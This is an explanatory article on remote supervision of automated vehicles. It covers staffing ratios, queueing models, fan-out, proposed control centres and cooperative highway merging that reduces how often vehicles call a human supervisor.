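# Supervising automated vehicles in mixed traffic: cooperative oversight and how far it scales

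## Remote supervision of automated vehicles: roles, delays and workload

In remote supervision, people outside a self-driving vehicle, often in an office hundreds of miles away, watch it, advise it or drive it when its own system cannot manage alone. Every operator of driverless vehicles relies on such people, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a March 2026 report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on seven companies in the United States. The companies call them agents, specialists or tacticians; this report uses "remote supervisor" for all of them. Demand for their work is growing as fleets grow. The number of commercial robotaxis worldwide more than doubled during 2025, to about 8,000 in roughly 20 cities, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in Salvador's *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (2026).

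Much of the commercial case for removing the driver is about wages, because the driver can account for more than half of the total cost of a conventional taxi. A robotaxi saves that wage but needs more expensive hardware, more maintenance and a control centre. If every vehicle also needed its own full-time remote supervisor, the operator would still be paying one person per moving vehicle on top of those added costs, so removing the driver saves money only when one person can supervise several vehicles.

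The size of the saving is still known only from models. Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston (2024), in *Modeling the operational and labor costs of autonomous robotaxi services*, built bottom-up cost models of a taxi service and a robotaxi service. According to Salvador's summary, their scenarios cut frontline jobs by 57% to 76%, leaving 24% to 43% in place, and the result depends on the assumed staffing ratios. Annual mileage and the share of time a vehicle spends in productive use had the largest effects on competitiveness. The number of vehicles per supervisor is therefore only one factor in the economics, but it determines how much of the driver's wage the operator saves.

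In *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic*, Hickert, Li and Wu (2021) also ask whether a safety-critical system can avoid having one human supervise one machine at all times. In mixed traffic, automated vehicles share the road with human drivers, which makes this difficult. If every vehicle were automated, the vehicles could coordinate who goes first, or a central computer could decide. Human drivers don't transmit their planned paths or take orders from a coordinator. They settle a merge by leaving a gap, or sometimes by waving. To stay safe near them, an automated vehicle has to allow for many things they might do next, and in some of those cases it ends up calling a person.

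### Who is driving at each moment

Most of the field's vocabulary comes from standard J3016, published by the engineering body SAE International. It defines the "dynamic driving task" as the moment-to-moment work of steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and responding to it. Whoever performs that task is driving, whether or not they are in the vehicle. The British standards body BSI (2023) uses "remote operations" to cover monitoring, assistance and driving.

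In continuous monitoring, a person watches one vehicle, or a screen showing several, for signs of trouble while each vehicle's own system drives. In remote assistance, the system also keeps driving, but a person responds to some event by giving it information or advice, such as that the object ahead is a shadow or that the left lane is the way around a road closure. In remote driving, a person drives the vehicle in real time over a communication link and therefore depends on the quality of that link.

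*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) divides an automated system's work into sensing, planning and acting, and distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving by where the human's input enters. If the input goes into sensing or planning, the system still determines how the vehicle moves, and the human is assisting. If it goes straight to the controllers or actuators, the human is driving. The operator's equipment doesn't determine which role they have, so the two are easy to confuse. For example, an operator could turn a steering wheel to indicate how they would treat a doubtful object, and the vehicle could process that as information about the object rather than as a steering command.

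Shi and colleagues do not count monitoring as a separate form of remote operation, because watching only makes sense when it serves some purpose. Separating it is still useful for estimating how many people a fleet needs, because a monitor's attention is occupied even when nothing happens, whereas an assistant who has answered one vehicle is free for the next. Sometimes an assistant also has to monitor. If an assistant tells a vehicle to proceed through a space where the vehicle has detected an object, it may leave the conditions it was designed for, and its own collision avoidance may no longer be reliable. Shi and colleagues hold that the assistant must then keep watching until the manoeuvre is over.

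Companies have chosen differently among these roles. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes agents who answer requests from the vehicle and do not continuously monitor any vehicle or group of vehicles. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Senator Markey that its specialists can only advise and that the truck accepts no remote steering or braking. Zoox's letter to Markey describes staff who monitor the fleet and give guidance when a vehicle requests it. Tesla allows direct control as a last resort. It says an operator can take over only at 2 mph or less and can then drive at no more than 10 mph.

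### Stopping, and why it does not end the problem

An automated vehicle can usually stop without help. The minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped state that a vehicle tries to reach when it cannot continue its trip, and the minimal risk manoeuvre is the driving needed to reach it. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, collected nearly 30 reasons for starting this manoeuvre, including a failed sensor, a lost radio connection, flash ice, poor lane markings and misbehaving passengers.

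A minimal risk condition is the least risky state available in the circumstances, which may still carry a lot of risk. A vehicle halted in a live motorway lane and one parked in a bay can both be in a minimal risk condition. An essay from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) describes an earlier proposal to rank the possible stopping places, from an active traffic lane through narrow and wide shoulders to a parking lot. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) applies a stricter definition to the manoeuvre, which excludes any vehicle that acts without analysing its surroundings, even if it happens to stop somewhere harmless.

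*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) collects public reports of robotaxis that stopped in bad places. In 2023, around ten stopped at the same time in San Francisco's North Beach district and blocked its narrow streets. During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several pulled over in places that partly obstructed traffic, including a ramp. In 2026, a robotaxi in Austin reportedly stopped in the road near a fatal shooting and got in the way of an emergency medical vehicle. These incidents show that a stopped vehicle can endanger people other than its passengers, but they can't show how often stops cause problems, because they were selected for having gone wrong and the stops that caused no trouble weren't counted.

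A stopped vehicle also still needs a supervisor. Kröger and Brettin report that under the European Union's rules, a fully automated vehicle may leave the minimal risk condition only after an operator or its self-checks confirm that the cause is gone. The international standard ISO 23793-1 always requires human interaction before the vehicle resumes. Stopping gives the remote supervisor more time but does not remove the task, and may lengthen it, because someone now has to work out why the vehicle stopped, whether the fault has cleared, and whether staying still is riskier than moving.

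### From request to safe response

Call any event in which a vehicle needs a human's attention a supervision request. The time between the request and a safe outcome has four parts:

- The wait for a free person. This is zero if someone is idle and has no fixed upper limit if nobody is.
- Link latency, the delay in sending pictures and data to the supervisor and commands or advice back. Companies may state it one-way or for the round trip, and the two are easy to mix up.
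- Takeover time, which the person needs in order to understand the scene and be ready to act safely.
- Carrying out the action, such as completing a merge or steering around a parked lorry.

Published figures often cover only one of these delays. Waymo's letter to Markey separates latency, which it gives in fractions of a second, from the time taken to assign, review and answer a request. It describes the average time for the whole exchange only as a matter of seconds.

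A car on a motorway at 30 metres per second (about 67 mph) travels 4.5 metres during a link delay of 150 milliseconds. Hickert and colleagues allow 5 to 8 seconds for a person to take control safely, and in that time the same car travels 150 to 240 metres. Although the link delay is much shorter, it affects every steering correction a remote driver makes, because the driver is responding to an old image and the correction takes more time to reach the wheels.

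How much this affects safety depends on the remote person's role. A Waymo vehicle keeps driving while it waits for advice, and the company says it resolves most requests itself before the agent replies. A slow reply then delays the passenger, or frustrates other road users if the vehicle is stopped in their lane. Hickert and colleagues study the opposite case, in which a remote person controls an automated vehicle as it merges onto a highway. That request cannot wait in a queue, because the merge will succeed or fail within seconds.

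### How much work the requests make

Suppose that a fleet produces 1,200 supervision requests an hour and that each one occupies a supervisor for 30 seconds on average. That is 36,000 seconds of work arriving every hour. One person has 3,600 seconds in an hour to give, so the work keeps ten people busy on average. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, calls this number the offered load:

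offered load = request rate × average handling time

Hickert and colleagues write the same quantity as λ/μ, where λ is the request rate and μ is the number of requests one person can finish per unit of time. With λ at 1,200 an hour and μ at 120 an hour, the result is again ten. Handling time runs from when a person picks up a request until they are free for another, so it includes takeover time but not the vehicle's wait beforehand. They estimate a handling time of 15 to 60 seconds for a merge. The same 1,200 requests would occupy five people at 15 seconds each and twenty at 60 seconds each.

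The request rate matters just as much. A total of 1,200 requests an hour could come from 1,200 vehicles that each need help once an hour, or from 12,000 that each need it once every ten hours. Senator Edward J. Markey's office found that all seven companies he asked refused to disclose how often their vehicles request human help, so nobody outside a company can calculate its offered load.

Ten supervisors would not be enough, because requests arrive at irregular intervals. One half-minute might bring fourteen and the next only six, and the four supervisors who are idle in the second half-minute cannot use that time to help in the first. Ten would be enough if requests arrived exactly three seconds apart and each took exactly 30 seconds, since the first supervisor would then become free just as the eleventh request arrived.

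Hickert and colleagues make the usual assumption that requests arrive independently of one another at a steady average rate (a Poisson process). In a control room with unlimited staff, this load of ten would keep more than ten people busy about 42% of the time, and fifteen or more about 8%. With exactly ten staff, if requests can wait, the queue tends to grow without limit because there is no spare capacity to make up for idle time. If requests cannot wait, about one in five arrives when nobody is free, by the standard loss formula of queueing theory.

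It is optimistic to assume that vehicles will need help independently of one another. Several causes on Kröger and Brettin's list, such as heavy rain, flash ice or a failed radio connection, can affect many vehicles in the same minute. If ten vehicles stop together, as in North Beach, they can occupy a whole ten-person team, even on an otherwise quiet day.

### Three measures of scale

Claims about how far remote supervision scales are based on at least three different measures, and a system can score well on one but poorly on another.

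The number of vehicles per supervisor on duty is the fleet size divided by the number of supervisors working at a given moment. Waymo's figures for February 2026, about 3,000 vehicles and 70 agents on duty, give a ratio of roughly 43. The fleet size needs careful interpretation because it normally includes vehicles that are charging or parked, which are unlikely to need assistance.

Vehicles per employee is the fleet size divided by the number of people employed to supervise it. Wage costs depend on this ratio rather than on vehicles per supervisor on duty, and it is always the lower of the two for a service that runs day and night. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, alternating four days a week with three, which averages 42 hours a week. Staffing one desk for all 168 hours of the week therefore takes four employees, not counting cover for illness and holidays, so 40 vehicles per supervisor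 on duty would be ten per employee. Breaks lower the ratio further. May Mobility, a shuttle and robotaxi company, says that a shift of 7 hours 45 minutes includes 6 hours 55 minutes of active work.

Coverage, which Hickert and colleagues call reliability, is the share of supervision requests that a free supervisor can take at once. At 99.9% coverage, one request in a thousand, on average, arrives when every supervisor is busy, which makes a crash possible but by no means certain. Coverage trades off against both staffing ratios. If 1,200 vehicles each send one 30-second request an hour, ten supervisors give a ratio of 120 vehicles per person but coverage of only 79%. With twenty supervisors, the ratio falls to 60 and coverage rises to 99.8%.

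For remote assistance, where the vehicle can usually wait, low coverage may mean little more than delay. The safety researcher Philip Koopman argues in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* that frequent calls for assistance are a concern for economies of scale, not for safety. He worries instead about a vehicle that should have called but didn't because it is "driving confused without realizing it". Such a vehicle sends no request, so it doesn't add to the offered load or lower the coverage figure.

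## Early proposals: control centres modelled on air traffic control

### Fan-out

Before there were robotaxi fleets to supervise, researchers asked how many search robots or drones one person could run at once. They called the number "fan-out". Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can work while its operator ignores it. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it working properly again. The usual formula combines the two:

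fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose an automated vehicle drives for 59 minutes between supervision requests and each request takes a person one minute. While that person helps one vehicle, 59 others can drive unattended, so the fan-out (the number of vehicles one person can supervise) is 59 ÷ 1 + 1 = 60.

*Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) uses a close variant that divides the time a robot is active by the interaction time. Its example is an ordinary car, which moves only while someone steers it. The car's active time and interaction time are therefore almost equal, so one person can drive only one car. The same limit applies to a remote driver while they are driving.

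Sixty vehicles that each make a one-minute request every hour produce an offered load of one, so the supervisor in the example is never idle. The formula works only if no two requests overlap. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, accounted for overlapping requests by adding waiting time to the interaction time. If vehicles in the example wait one minute on average, fan-out falls to 59 ÷ (1 + 1) + 1, or about 30.

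Cummings and Mitchell then measured the waits. Twelve people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones in two half-hour sessions. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds when the operator was busy with another drone, and 264 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed that they needed attention. Including the waits lowered the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the computer helped. The 36% drop came from the most automated version, in which the computer armed and fired weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Only three people used each version, so the experiment is weak evidence about which design is best, but unnoticed problems accounted for most of the waiting in both the easier and the harder session.

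A vehicle that sends an alert removes much of that delay, provided it can detect that it needs help. Koopman worries about vehicles too confused to do this, and with them the delay would return.

Trust also affects fan-out. Olsen and Wood found that their first estimates of neglect time were too high, because people gave robots short, easy goals and redirected them before they got into trouble. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this with a new formula that separates the time a robot can manage alone from the time its operator thinks it can. The study confirmed that the two most common older formulas overestimate fan-out. On this account, better software lets a supervisor cover more vehicles only if the supervisor also trusts it.

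*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* seems to point the other way, reporting that the largest useful team is always at least as big as fan-out. The disagreement is probably over what counts as useful. An extra robot surveying a field can add to the area covered even if it spends part of the day waiting, whereas a car waiting in a traffic lane obstructs other road users.

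### A national control centre

Hampshire, Bao and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond safety drivers*, proposed that the United States supervise driverless vehicles through a nationwide system modelled on air traffic control. Local, regional and national centres would divide the work and hand a vehicle over as it moved between their areas. A private firm could run the system under a federal contract, much as a private non-profit runs air traffic control in Canada. Hampshire and colleagues expected that having each company run its own centre instead would take more staff in total.

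The people in these centres would not drive. They would help vehicles to plan a path or identify an object, which makes this a form of remote assistance. Hampshire and colleagues accept that a person called at the last moment is too slow to prevent a crash, so they want the vehicle to collect human answers before it needs them:

1. Software in the vehicle estimates how likely it is to need help 10 to 30 seconds from now.
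2. If the likelihood passes a threshold, the vehicle contacts the centre and sends its data.
3. The centre's computers generate several situations that could follow and present them to people sitting in driving simulators.
4. Each person responds as they would on the road, and the centre sends the responses to the vehicle.
5. If one of the situations arises, the vehicle already has a human response to it and can use it immediately.

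The whole exchange should take five seconds or less. Support for this comes from earlier laboratory work, in which groups of people coordinated by software responded in under 0.3 seconds, and answers prepared in advance were available within 3.5 milliseconds. Those problems were simple and fully controlled, whereas events at a real junction can unfold in vastly more ways. Hampshire and colleagues name scaling up to that many possibilities as the remaining challenge.

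Hampshire and colleagues motivate their proposal with the case of the Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Its laser sensor first detected her six seconds before the impact, and for 4.7 of those seconds the software could not identify her with confidence. Hampshire and colleagues argue that a remote centre could have used that time. It would have been very tight, because the detection came too late to ask for help ten seconds ahead, and 4.7 seconds is slightly less than the five they allow for the exchange.

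They did not build or simulate the centre. Their numbers come from a queueing calculation of how many people it would need, which assumes that:

- automated vehicles have a penetration rate of 10%, meaning that they make up a tenth of the vehicles on the road;
- each has one disengagement (an event in which the automated system can't continue and a human must step in) per 11,000 miles, about the lowest rate that any company reported from testing in California in 2018;
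- each disengagement occupies one person for ten minutes;
- the centre must reach 99.9% coverage.

To find the staff required, they use the Erlang-B formula, the standard loss formula behind the coverage figures in the previous section. It can be worked out one supervisor at a time. With no supervisors, the share of requests missed is 1. After that,

share missed with C supervisors = q × m ÷ (C + q × m)

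where q is the offered load and m is the share missed with one supervisor fewer. For the 60 vehicles in the fan-out example, q is 1. One supervisor misses 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or half of the requests. Two miss a fifth and three miss a sixteenth. It takes six to reach 99.9% coverage, so a fan-out of 60 turns into ten vehicles per supervisor when requests arrive at random and none can wait.

Larger fleets need fewer supervisors per vehicle. Six hundred such vehicles need 21 supervisors for the same coverage, or one for about every 29 vehicles, because busy moments in one part of the fleet tend to coincide with quiet ones elsewhere. This is the argument for pooling, in which one team serves several regions or fleets. The city estimates clearly show the same effect. Hampshire and colleagues calculate that Buffalo would need 13 supervisors at its busiest hour and New York 103, which is eight times as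 many people for about 17 times as much driving.

The paper's best-known figure is that one remote driver could replace 14,840 human drivers. It assumes one supervisor for every 200 million miles driven in a year, divided by the 13,476 miles that the average American drives. The city estimates don't support it. New York's traffic covers 93.5 billion miles a year, of which a tenth would be automated. Split among 103 supervisors, the automated miles come to about 91 million each, or the mileage of roughly 6,700 average drivers. In Buffalo the figure is about 3,100 drivers. The supervisor counts also include only the people on duty at the busiest hour, not everyone employed, and the drivers they "replace" average only 37 miles a day.

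Even the lower figures are far from current practice. In February 2026, Waymo had one agent on duty for about every 43 vehicles. Robotaxis drive much further than private cars, but not nearly far enough to explain the gap. A more likely explanation is how often vehicles request help. Disengagements in tests are occasions when the automation had to hand over to a human, whereas a driverless vehicle can ask for advice while it keeps driving, and may do so much more often than once in 11,000 miles.

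### Why batches need more staff

The staffing estimates also assume that one person handles each disengagement, although the proposal relies on several people answering at once to make the centre fast. Hampshire and colleagues say that their figures are therefore a lower bound. Three of them had already studied the group version in a separate paper with a similar title. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) treats every disengagement as a batch of tasks that reach the centre together. A bigger batch lets the vehicle prepare for more possible futures, or lets several people check the same one.

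Take the load of ten from the previous section, with 1,200 requests an hour at 30 seconds each. If the requests are independent, the number of people they keep busy varies around ten with a standard deviation of about 3.2. Now let the same 1,200 requests arrive as 120 batches of ten. The average is still ten, but the requests in a batch can't offset one another, because they all start at the same moment. For batches of n tasks with randomly varying (exponential) handling times, the spread is given by

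variance = load × (n + 1) ÷ 2

Here the variance rises from 10 to 55 and the standard deviation rises to 7.4. A manager who follows the rough rule of staffing for two standard deviations above the average needs 17 people for the independent requests and 25 for the batches.

Daw and colleagues show that, when batches are large, doubling the batch size exactly doubles the staff required, while doubling the number of batches less than doubles it. A planner who treats batches as a higher rate of single requests will always hire too few people. With batches, coverage can also mean either that somebody is free to start on part of the batch or that enough people are free to start on all of it, which is a harder target.

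Daw and colleagues applied the model to a fleet of New York taxis, each driving 70,000 miles a year with one disengagement per 5,205 miles and tasks that take a minute. With batches of 500 tasks, the centre needed no more than one person per vehicle once the fleet reached 1,000 taxis, and smaller batches needed far fewer people. They count this in favour of remote supervision. But the same assumptions give only about three disengagements every two hours across the fleet. Hundreds of people would be on duty to work for a minute or two an hour, which makes sense only if they can do other work in between and drop it instantly.

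Events on the road can also cause batches of requests. Hampshire and colleagues give the example of a fallen tree, where the first vehicle to reach it requests help and so do the vehicles behind. To allow for such clusters, they recalculated their estimates with a higher variance. The estimate for New York rose from 103 supervisors to 111 with moderate clustering and to 122 in the "highly bursty" case, where the variance is four times the average. By the formula above, batches of seven would produce that variance. This is a mild test for a city, where a single power cut can affect far more than seven vehicles, as the San Francisco blackout of December 2025 did.

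### Remote drivers for ride-hailing

Remote driving can reduce the number of drivers a fleet needs even if its vehicles cannot drive themselves, because each vehicle needs a driver only while it is moving. In *Human in the Loop Automation*, Benjaafar, Wang and Yang (2025) model a ride-hailing service in which remote drivers do all the driving. The University of Minnesota's *Could Remote Drivers Be the Future of Ride Hailing?* explains that a central command centre would match each customer with a vehicle and a driver. When the ride ends, the driver can switch to a vehicle on the other side of the city, while a conventional driver would have to travel there.

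The number of drivers the service needs depends on how busy its vehicles are (see Yang, 2023, *Essays on On-Demand Transportation Services*). If there are plenty of vehicles for the demand, many are parked at any moment, so the operator can cut the number of drivers substantially with little effect on the share of customers served.

If vehicles are scarce, reducing the number of drivers can increase the number of customers served. With a driver for every vehicle, nearly all vehicles are in use at busy times, so the next customer gets whichever one is free, perhaps from several miles away, and the driver spends a long time on the pick-up. With somewhat fewer drivers, there are always some idle vehicles around the city, and a driver who becomes free can take one close to the customer. Each driver then completes more rides per hour, which up to a point outweighs having fewer drivers. Where customers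 are willing to queue, having fewer drivers can stabilise a queue that would otherwise keep growing.

These results don't give a single ratio of drivers to vehicles, but they do imply a minimum number of drivers. If on average 60 out of 100 vehicles are carrying or fetching a customer, the service needs at least 60 remote drivers, which is fewer than two vehicles per driver. Savings of that size may be worthwhile for a taxi company, but remote assistance offers much larger ones, because an assistant is busy for only a small part of the trip and a remote driver for all of it.

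### Ranking vehicles by need

A small team can also supervise more vehicles if software decides which vehicle gets attention first. In *Scaled Autonomy* (2019), Swamy, Reddy and colleagues reasoned that people choose well among a few robots but lose track of many. They therefore recorded which of four robots a person chose to control, fitted a model to those choices, and used the model to choose among twelve.

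The model gives every robot a score based on its current state, and assumes that the chance of a person choosing a robot is proportional to e raised to that score. Each choice is therefore evidence that the chosen robot needed help more than the other three. A simpler method labels the chosen robot "needs help" and the rest "fine", which is wrong whenever two robots are in trouble at once. In simulations with an artificial operator whose preferences were known, the model picked the same robot as the operator 79% of the time, and the simpler method did so 32% of the time.

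Twelve people then tried the software on a navigation task in a video game, where robots had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. They scored significantly better when the software switched them between the twelve robots than when they chose for themselves. They also felt more successful with automatic switching, but the difference was no longer significant after they saw their scores. In an earlier pilot, Swamy and colleagues had only highlighted the suggested robot, which people found confusing. In the only test on physical hardware, one of the researchers steered up to three small robots around a laboratory track.

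In *Fleet-DAgger*, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) extended the idea to several supervisors and to robots that learn from the help they get. At every step, software ranks the robots and assigns each free supervisor to the highest-ranked robot without a supervisor. Their preferred ranking puts stuck robots first, then those unsure what to do, then those at risk of getting stuck. They judged it by "return on human effort", the fleet's total successes divided by the human time spent, adjusted for the numbers of robots and people.

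In simulations with 100 robots and ten trained programs acting as supervisors, this ranking achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. With two human supervisors and four robot arms pushing blocks, it did only slightly better than the alternatives. One reason was that people often choose arbitrarily between equally good moves, so a robot trained on their choices could register high uncertainty when it needed no help. Hoque and colleagues also assume that supervisors understand each robot's situation perfectly and switch between robots instantly, and that there is no network delay. These assumptions leave out most of the delays that matter for a vehicle in traffic.

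Later work has not settled how people should step in. *HECTOR* (2026), a paper on supervising robot fleets with continuing tasks, finds that many existing methods still limit operators to static displays or to plans they can examine only afterwards.

Ranking works in these experiments because the robots can wait. In *Fleet-DAgger*, a stuck robot stays idle until someone resets it, and at the start of training the software leaves stuck robots idle so that supervisors can spend their time teaching the others. Waiting reduces output, but helping the robots in a good order limits the loss. A robotaxi parked safely at the kerb can wait in much the same way. The robots' learning can also reduce how often they need help.

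A merging vehicle cannot wait for help. If ten supervisors are all guiding merges when two more vehicles need help, every task is equally urgent, so the ranking only determines which vehicles go without it. Coverage improves only with more supervisors or fewer requests. Hickert and colleagues try to reduce requests by having automated vehicles make room for one another.

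## Cooperative merging: when the vehicles call a human

An automated vehicle joining an empty highway has little to do but stay in its lane, so a supervisor who took over every merge would spend much of the day on merges that needed no help. Hickert and colleagues first set a rule for when a merging vehicle should call a supervisor, then work out how other automated vehicles on the highway can make those calls rarer. They were describing a possible future service, since nobody was using remote supervision or coordinated automated vehicles at highway speed when the journal version of their paper came out in 2023, according to MIT News' *Exploring new methods for increasing safety and reliability of autonomous vehicles*.

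### The trigger rule

A remote supervisor takes control of a merging vehicle when two things are true at once:

- The merging vehicle could reach the merge point within a set time, the horizon.
- At least one vehicle already on the highway could reach the merge point within the same time.

"Could reach" means that the vehicle would get there if it accelerated as hard as it can, starting now. The distance it would cover is

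d = vt + ½at²

where v is its current speed, a is its maximum acceleration and t is the horizon. The stretch of road of that length in front of the vehicle is its reachable zone. If the merge point lies outside either vehicle's zone, the two cannot collide there within the horizon, so the merging vehicle doesn't need a supervisor yet. Once a supervisor takes control, they keep it until the merge is over.

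Hickert and colleagues set the horizon to their takeover time of 5 to 8 seconds. Suppose a highway car is doing 30 metres per second (67 mph), a merging car is doing 20, and both can accelerate at 3 m/s². With a 5-second horizon, the highway car's zone is 30 × 5 + ½ × 3 × 25 = 187.5 metres long, and the merging car's is 137.5 metres. A supervisor takes over if the merging car is within 137.5 metres of the merge point while any highway car is within 187.5 metres of it. An 8-second horizon extends the zones to 336 metres for the highway car and 256 metres for the merging car, so allowing people more time to take over means that more merges need a supervisor.

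The rule is deliberately cautious. At a steady 30 metres per second, the highway car would need 6.25 seconds to cross its 187.5-metre zone. In a follow-up study, *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, Hickert, Yan and Wu (2024) point out that drivers rarely use their maximum acceleration, so a supervisor usually has well over five seconds. The rule also produces some unnecessary requests. If the highway car is 30 metres from the merge point and the merging car is 130 metres from it, the highway car will normally pass that point five seconds before the merging car arrives, but a supervisor still takes control. Avoiding such requests would require predicting what the human driver will do.

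The zone covers the worst case only if a is the highest acceleration the car is capable of. Hickert and colleagues simulate human drivers with the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for how a driver speeds up and slows down behind the car in front. The model has its own "maximum acceleration", but this describes ordinary driving. *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* gives a typical value of 0.73 m/s², at which a car takes 45 seconds to reach 100 km/h, although a car of average power can do it in 10 to 20 seconds. *Agents for Traffic Simulation* (2008) compares settings of 1.4 and 3 m/s². Setting a to 0.73 m/s² would shrink the highway car's zone from 187.5 to 159 metres, and a driver accelerating at 3 m/s² would cross the smaller zone in 4.4 seconds.

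With the right value, the rule ensures that a vehicle calls for a human in time, but it doesn't guarantee that nobody crashes. The human must still be free and drive well, and Hickert and colleagues acknowledge that this human backup can make mistakes.

Every merging vehicle has to reach the merge point at some stage, so whether it needs a supervisor depends mostly on the highway traffic. The number of requests per hour is roughly

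merges by automated vehicles per hour × chance that a highway vehicle could reach the merge point

Multiplying this by the handling time gives the offered load. Cooperation reduces the load by lowering that chance.

### A highway bent into a ring

To calculate the chance, Hickert and colleagues replace the highway with a single-lane ring road that vehicles enter and leave by ramps. Traffic researchers often use rings because a few vehicles on one can produce the same kinds of congestion as an endless road. The ring has length c and carries R vehicles. Each vehicle is equally likely to be anywhere on the ring, although its position may depend on where the others are.

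A vehicle with a reachable zone of length d can reach the merge point if it is somewhere on the last d metres before it. The chance of that is d ÷ c. Adding up all the vehicles gives an upper limit:

chance that some vehicle could reach the merge point ≤ (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_R) ÷ c

The true chance is usually lower, because the sum double-counts moments when two vehicles could both reach the merge point. On a ring 1,875 metres long, the highway car with the 187.5-metre zone contributes 0.1 to the sum. Distances from here on are in ring lengths, so c is 1 and d for this car is 0.1. Hickert and colleagues use 0.1 and 0.01 for d in their worked examples.

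They distinguish three types of automated vehicle, which affect the sum in different ways.

An unconnected vehicle drives itself but shares no data. Other vehicles have no more information about its next move than about a human driver's, so it contributes its full zone, as a human driver does.

A connected vehicle transmits its planned path for the next few seconds. The merging vehicle then knows where the connected vehicle will be at the end of the horizon, and its zone shrinks to the length of the vehicle itself, plus a safety margin if the designer wants one. A 5-metre car now contributes 5 metres to the sum instead of 187.5. With S connected vehicles among the R on the ring, the limit becomes

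(zones of the R − S other vehicles + lengths of the S connected vehicles) ÷ c

Shrinking the zone this far is safe because the vehicles repeat the check continuously. If a connected vehicle and a merging vehicle were going to meet at the merge point at noon, the check five seconds earlier would detect the conflict, because the connected vehicle's plan would place it there at noon and the merging vehicle would be close enough to arrive at the same time. This works only if the connected vehicle follows its announced plan.

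A cooperative vehicle shares its path and changes its speed to keep the merge point clear when another vehicle needs it. Given enough notice, it never causes a request itself, so its own length also drops out of the sum. The gain from this is only 5 metres per vehicle. Cooperation matters mainly because of its effect on the human drivers behind the vehicle.

The engineering standard SAE J3216 uses a similar scale. *Toward Cooperative Driving in Mixed Traffic* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as covering vehicles that share their current state, share their intentions, seek agreement or follow instructions. Connected vehicles share intentions, and cooperative ones also act on the intentions of others, though they don't have to negotiate. The usual approach to merging, according to *Decentralized Merging Control of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2025), is for "granter" vehicles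 on the highway to make space for "requester" vehicles on the ramp. Hickert and colleagues use the same manoeuvre to reduce how often a person has to step in.

### Holding back the drivers behind

Nobody can overtake on a single-lane road, so if a cooperative vehicle slows down to leave the merge point free, every human driver behind it has to slow down too. Only human drivers between the merge point and the nearest cooperative vehicle can still cause a request.

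To see how much this helps, take one human-driven vehicle at a distance h before the merge point, where h is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. This vehicle causes a request only if h is no greater than d and all S cooperative vehicles are further from the merge point than it is. If positions are independent, each cooperative vehicle is further away with probability 1 − h, so all of them are with probability (1 − h)^S. Adding this up over every position within reach of the merge point gives

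∫₀ᵈ (1 − h)^S dh = (1 − (1 − d)^(S+1)) ÷ (S + 1)

With no cooperative vehicles, the formula gives d, as it should. With d = 0.1 and S = 5, it gives (1 − 0.9⁶) ÷ 6 = 0.469 ÷ 6, or about 0.078. Each human driver would contribute 0.1 without blocking, so five cooperative vehicles cut that contribution by 21.9%.

The cut grows with the number of cooperative vehicles, reaching 49% with fifteen. It also grows with the length of the zone. If d is only 0.01, five cooperative vehicles cut the contribution by 2.5%, because a driver that close to the merge point rarely has a cooperative vehicle in front.

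The calculation so far places human drivers at random. In practice, a vehicle that slows down in a single lane collects a queue, so Hickert and colleagues repeat the calculation with human drivers bunched behind the nearest cooperative vehicle. In their formula, a human driver is about 2.7 times as likely to be immediately behind that vehicle as immediately in front. With d = 0.1 and S = 5, each human driver's contribution falls to 0.056, a cut of about 44%. This slightly understates the cut, because the formula places the drivers ahead of the cooperative vehicle closer to the merge point than one would expect. If those drivers are spread evenly instead, the contribution falls to 0.052, a cut of about 48%.

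Bunching helps by moving some human drivers away from the merge point and leaving more of the others stuck behind a cooperative vehicle. In the 44% case, the change of position alone lowers the contribution from 0.1 to 0.089, and blocking accounts for the rest. When d is 0.01, the total cut is still 30%, but nearly all of it comes from the change of position, with blocking reducing the figure from 0.0074 to 0.0070. The result for short zones therefore depends almost entirely on where the formula places the human drivers. Hickert and colleagues chose the formula because it was simple enough to solve exactly and did not base it on measurements of traffic behind a slowing vehicle, so the 44% and 48% are better read as illustrations than as forecasts.

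A simulation in their 2021 version gives better evidence that vehicles can produce this effect. It had 32 vehicles, one to five of them automated, on a 3,200-metre ring. The automated vehicles were trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards and penalties. The reward depended on speed, with a penalty for every step in which a supervisor was active. The trained vehicles reduced supervision time by at least 10% compared with connected vehicles in every case, although their own reachable zones were still full length. The training did not specify how to arrange the human drivers, so the benefit does not depend on the bunching formula.

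### When the sum says nothing

The road-wide limit has a serious weakness because it can exceed 1, and a probability can't be more than 1 anyway. Hickert and colleagues put 16 vehicles on the ring for their tables. If none of them cooperates or shares its path and d is 0.1, the sum is 1.6, which is uninformative as an upper limit.

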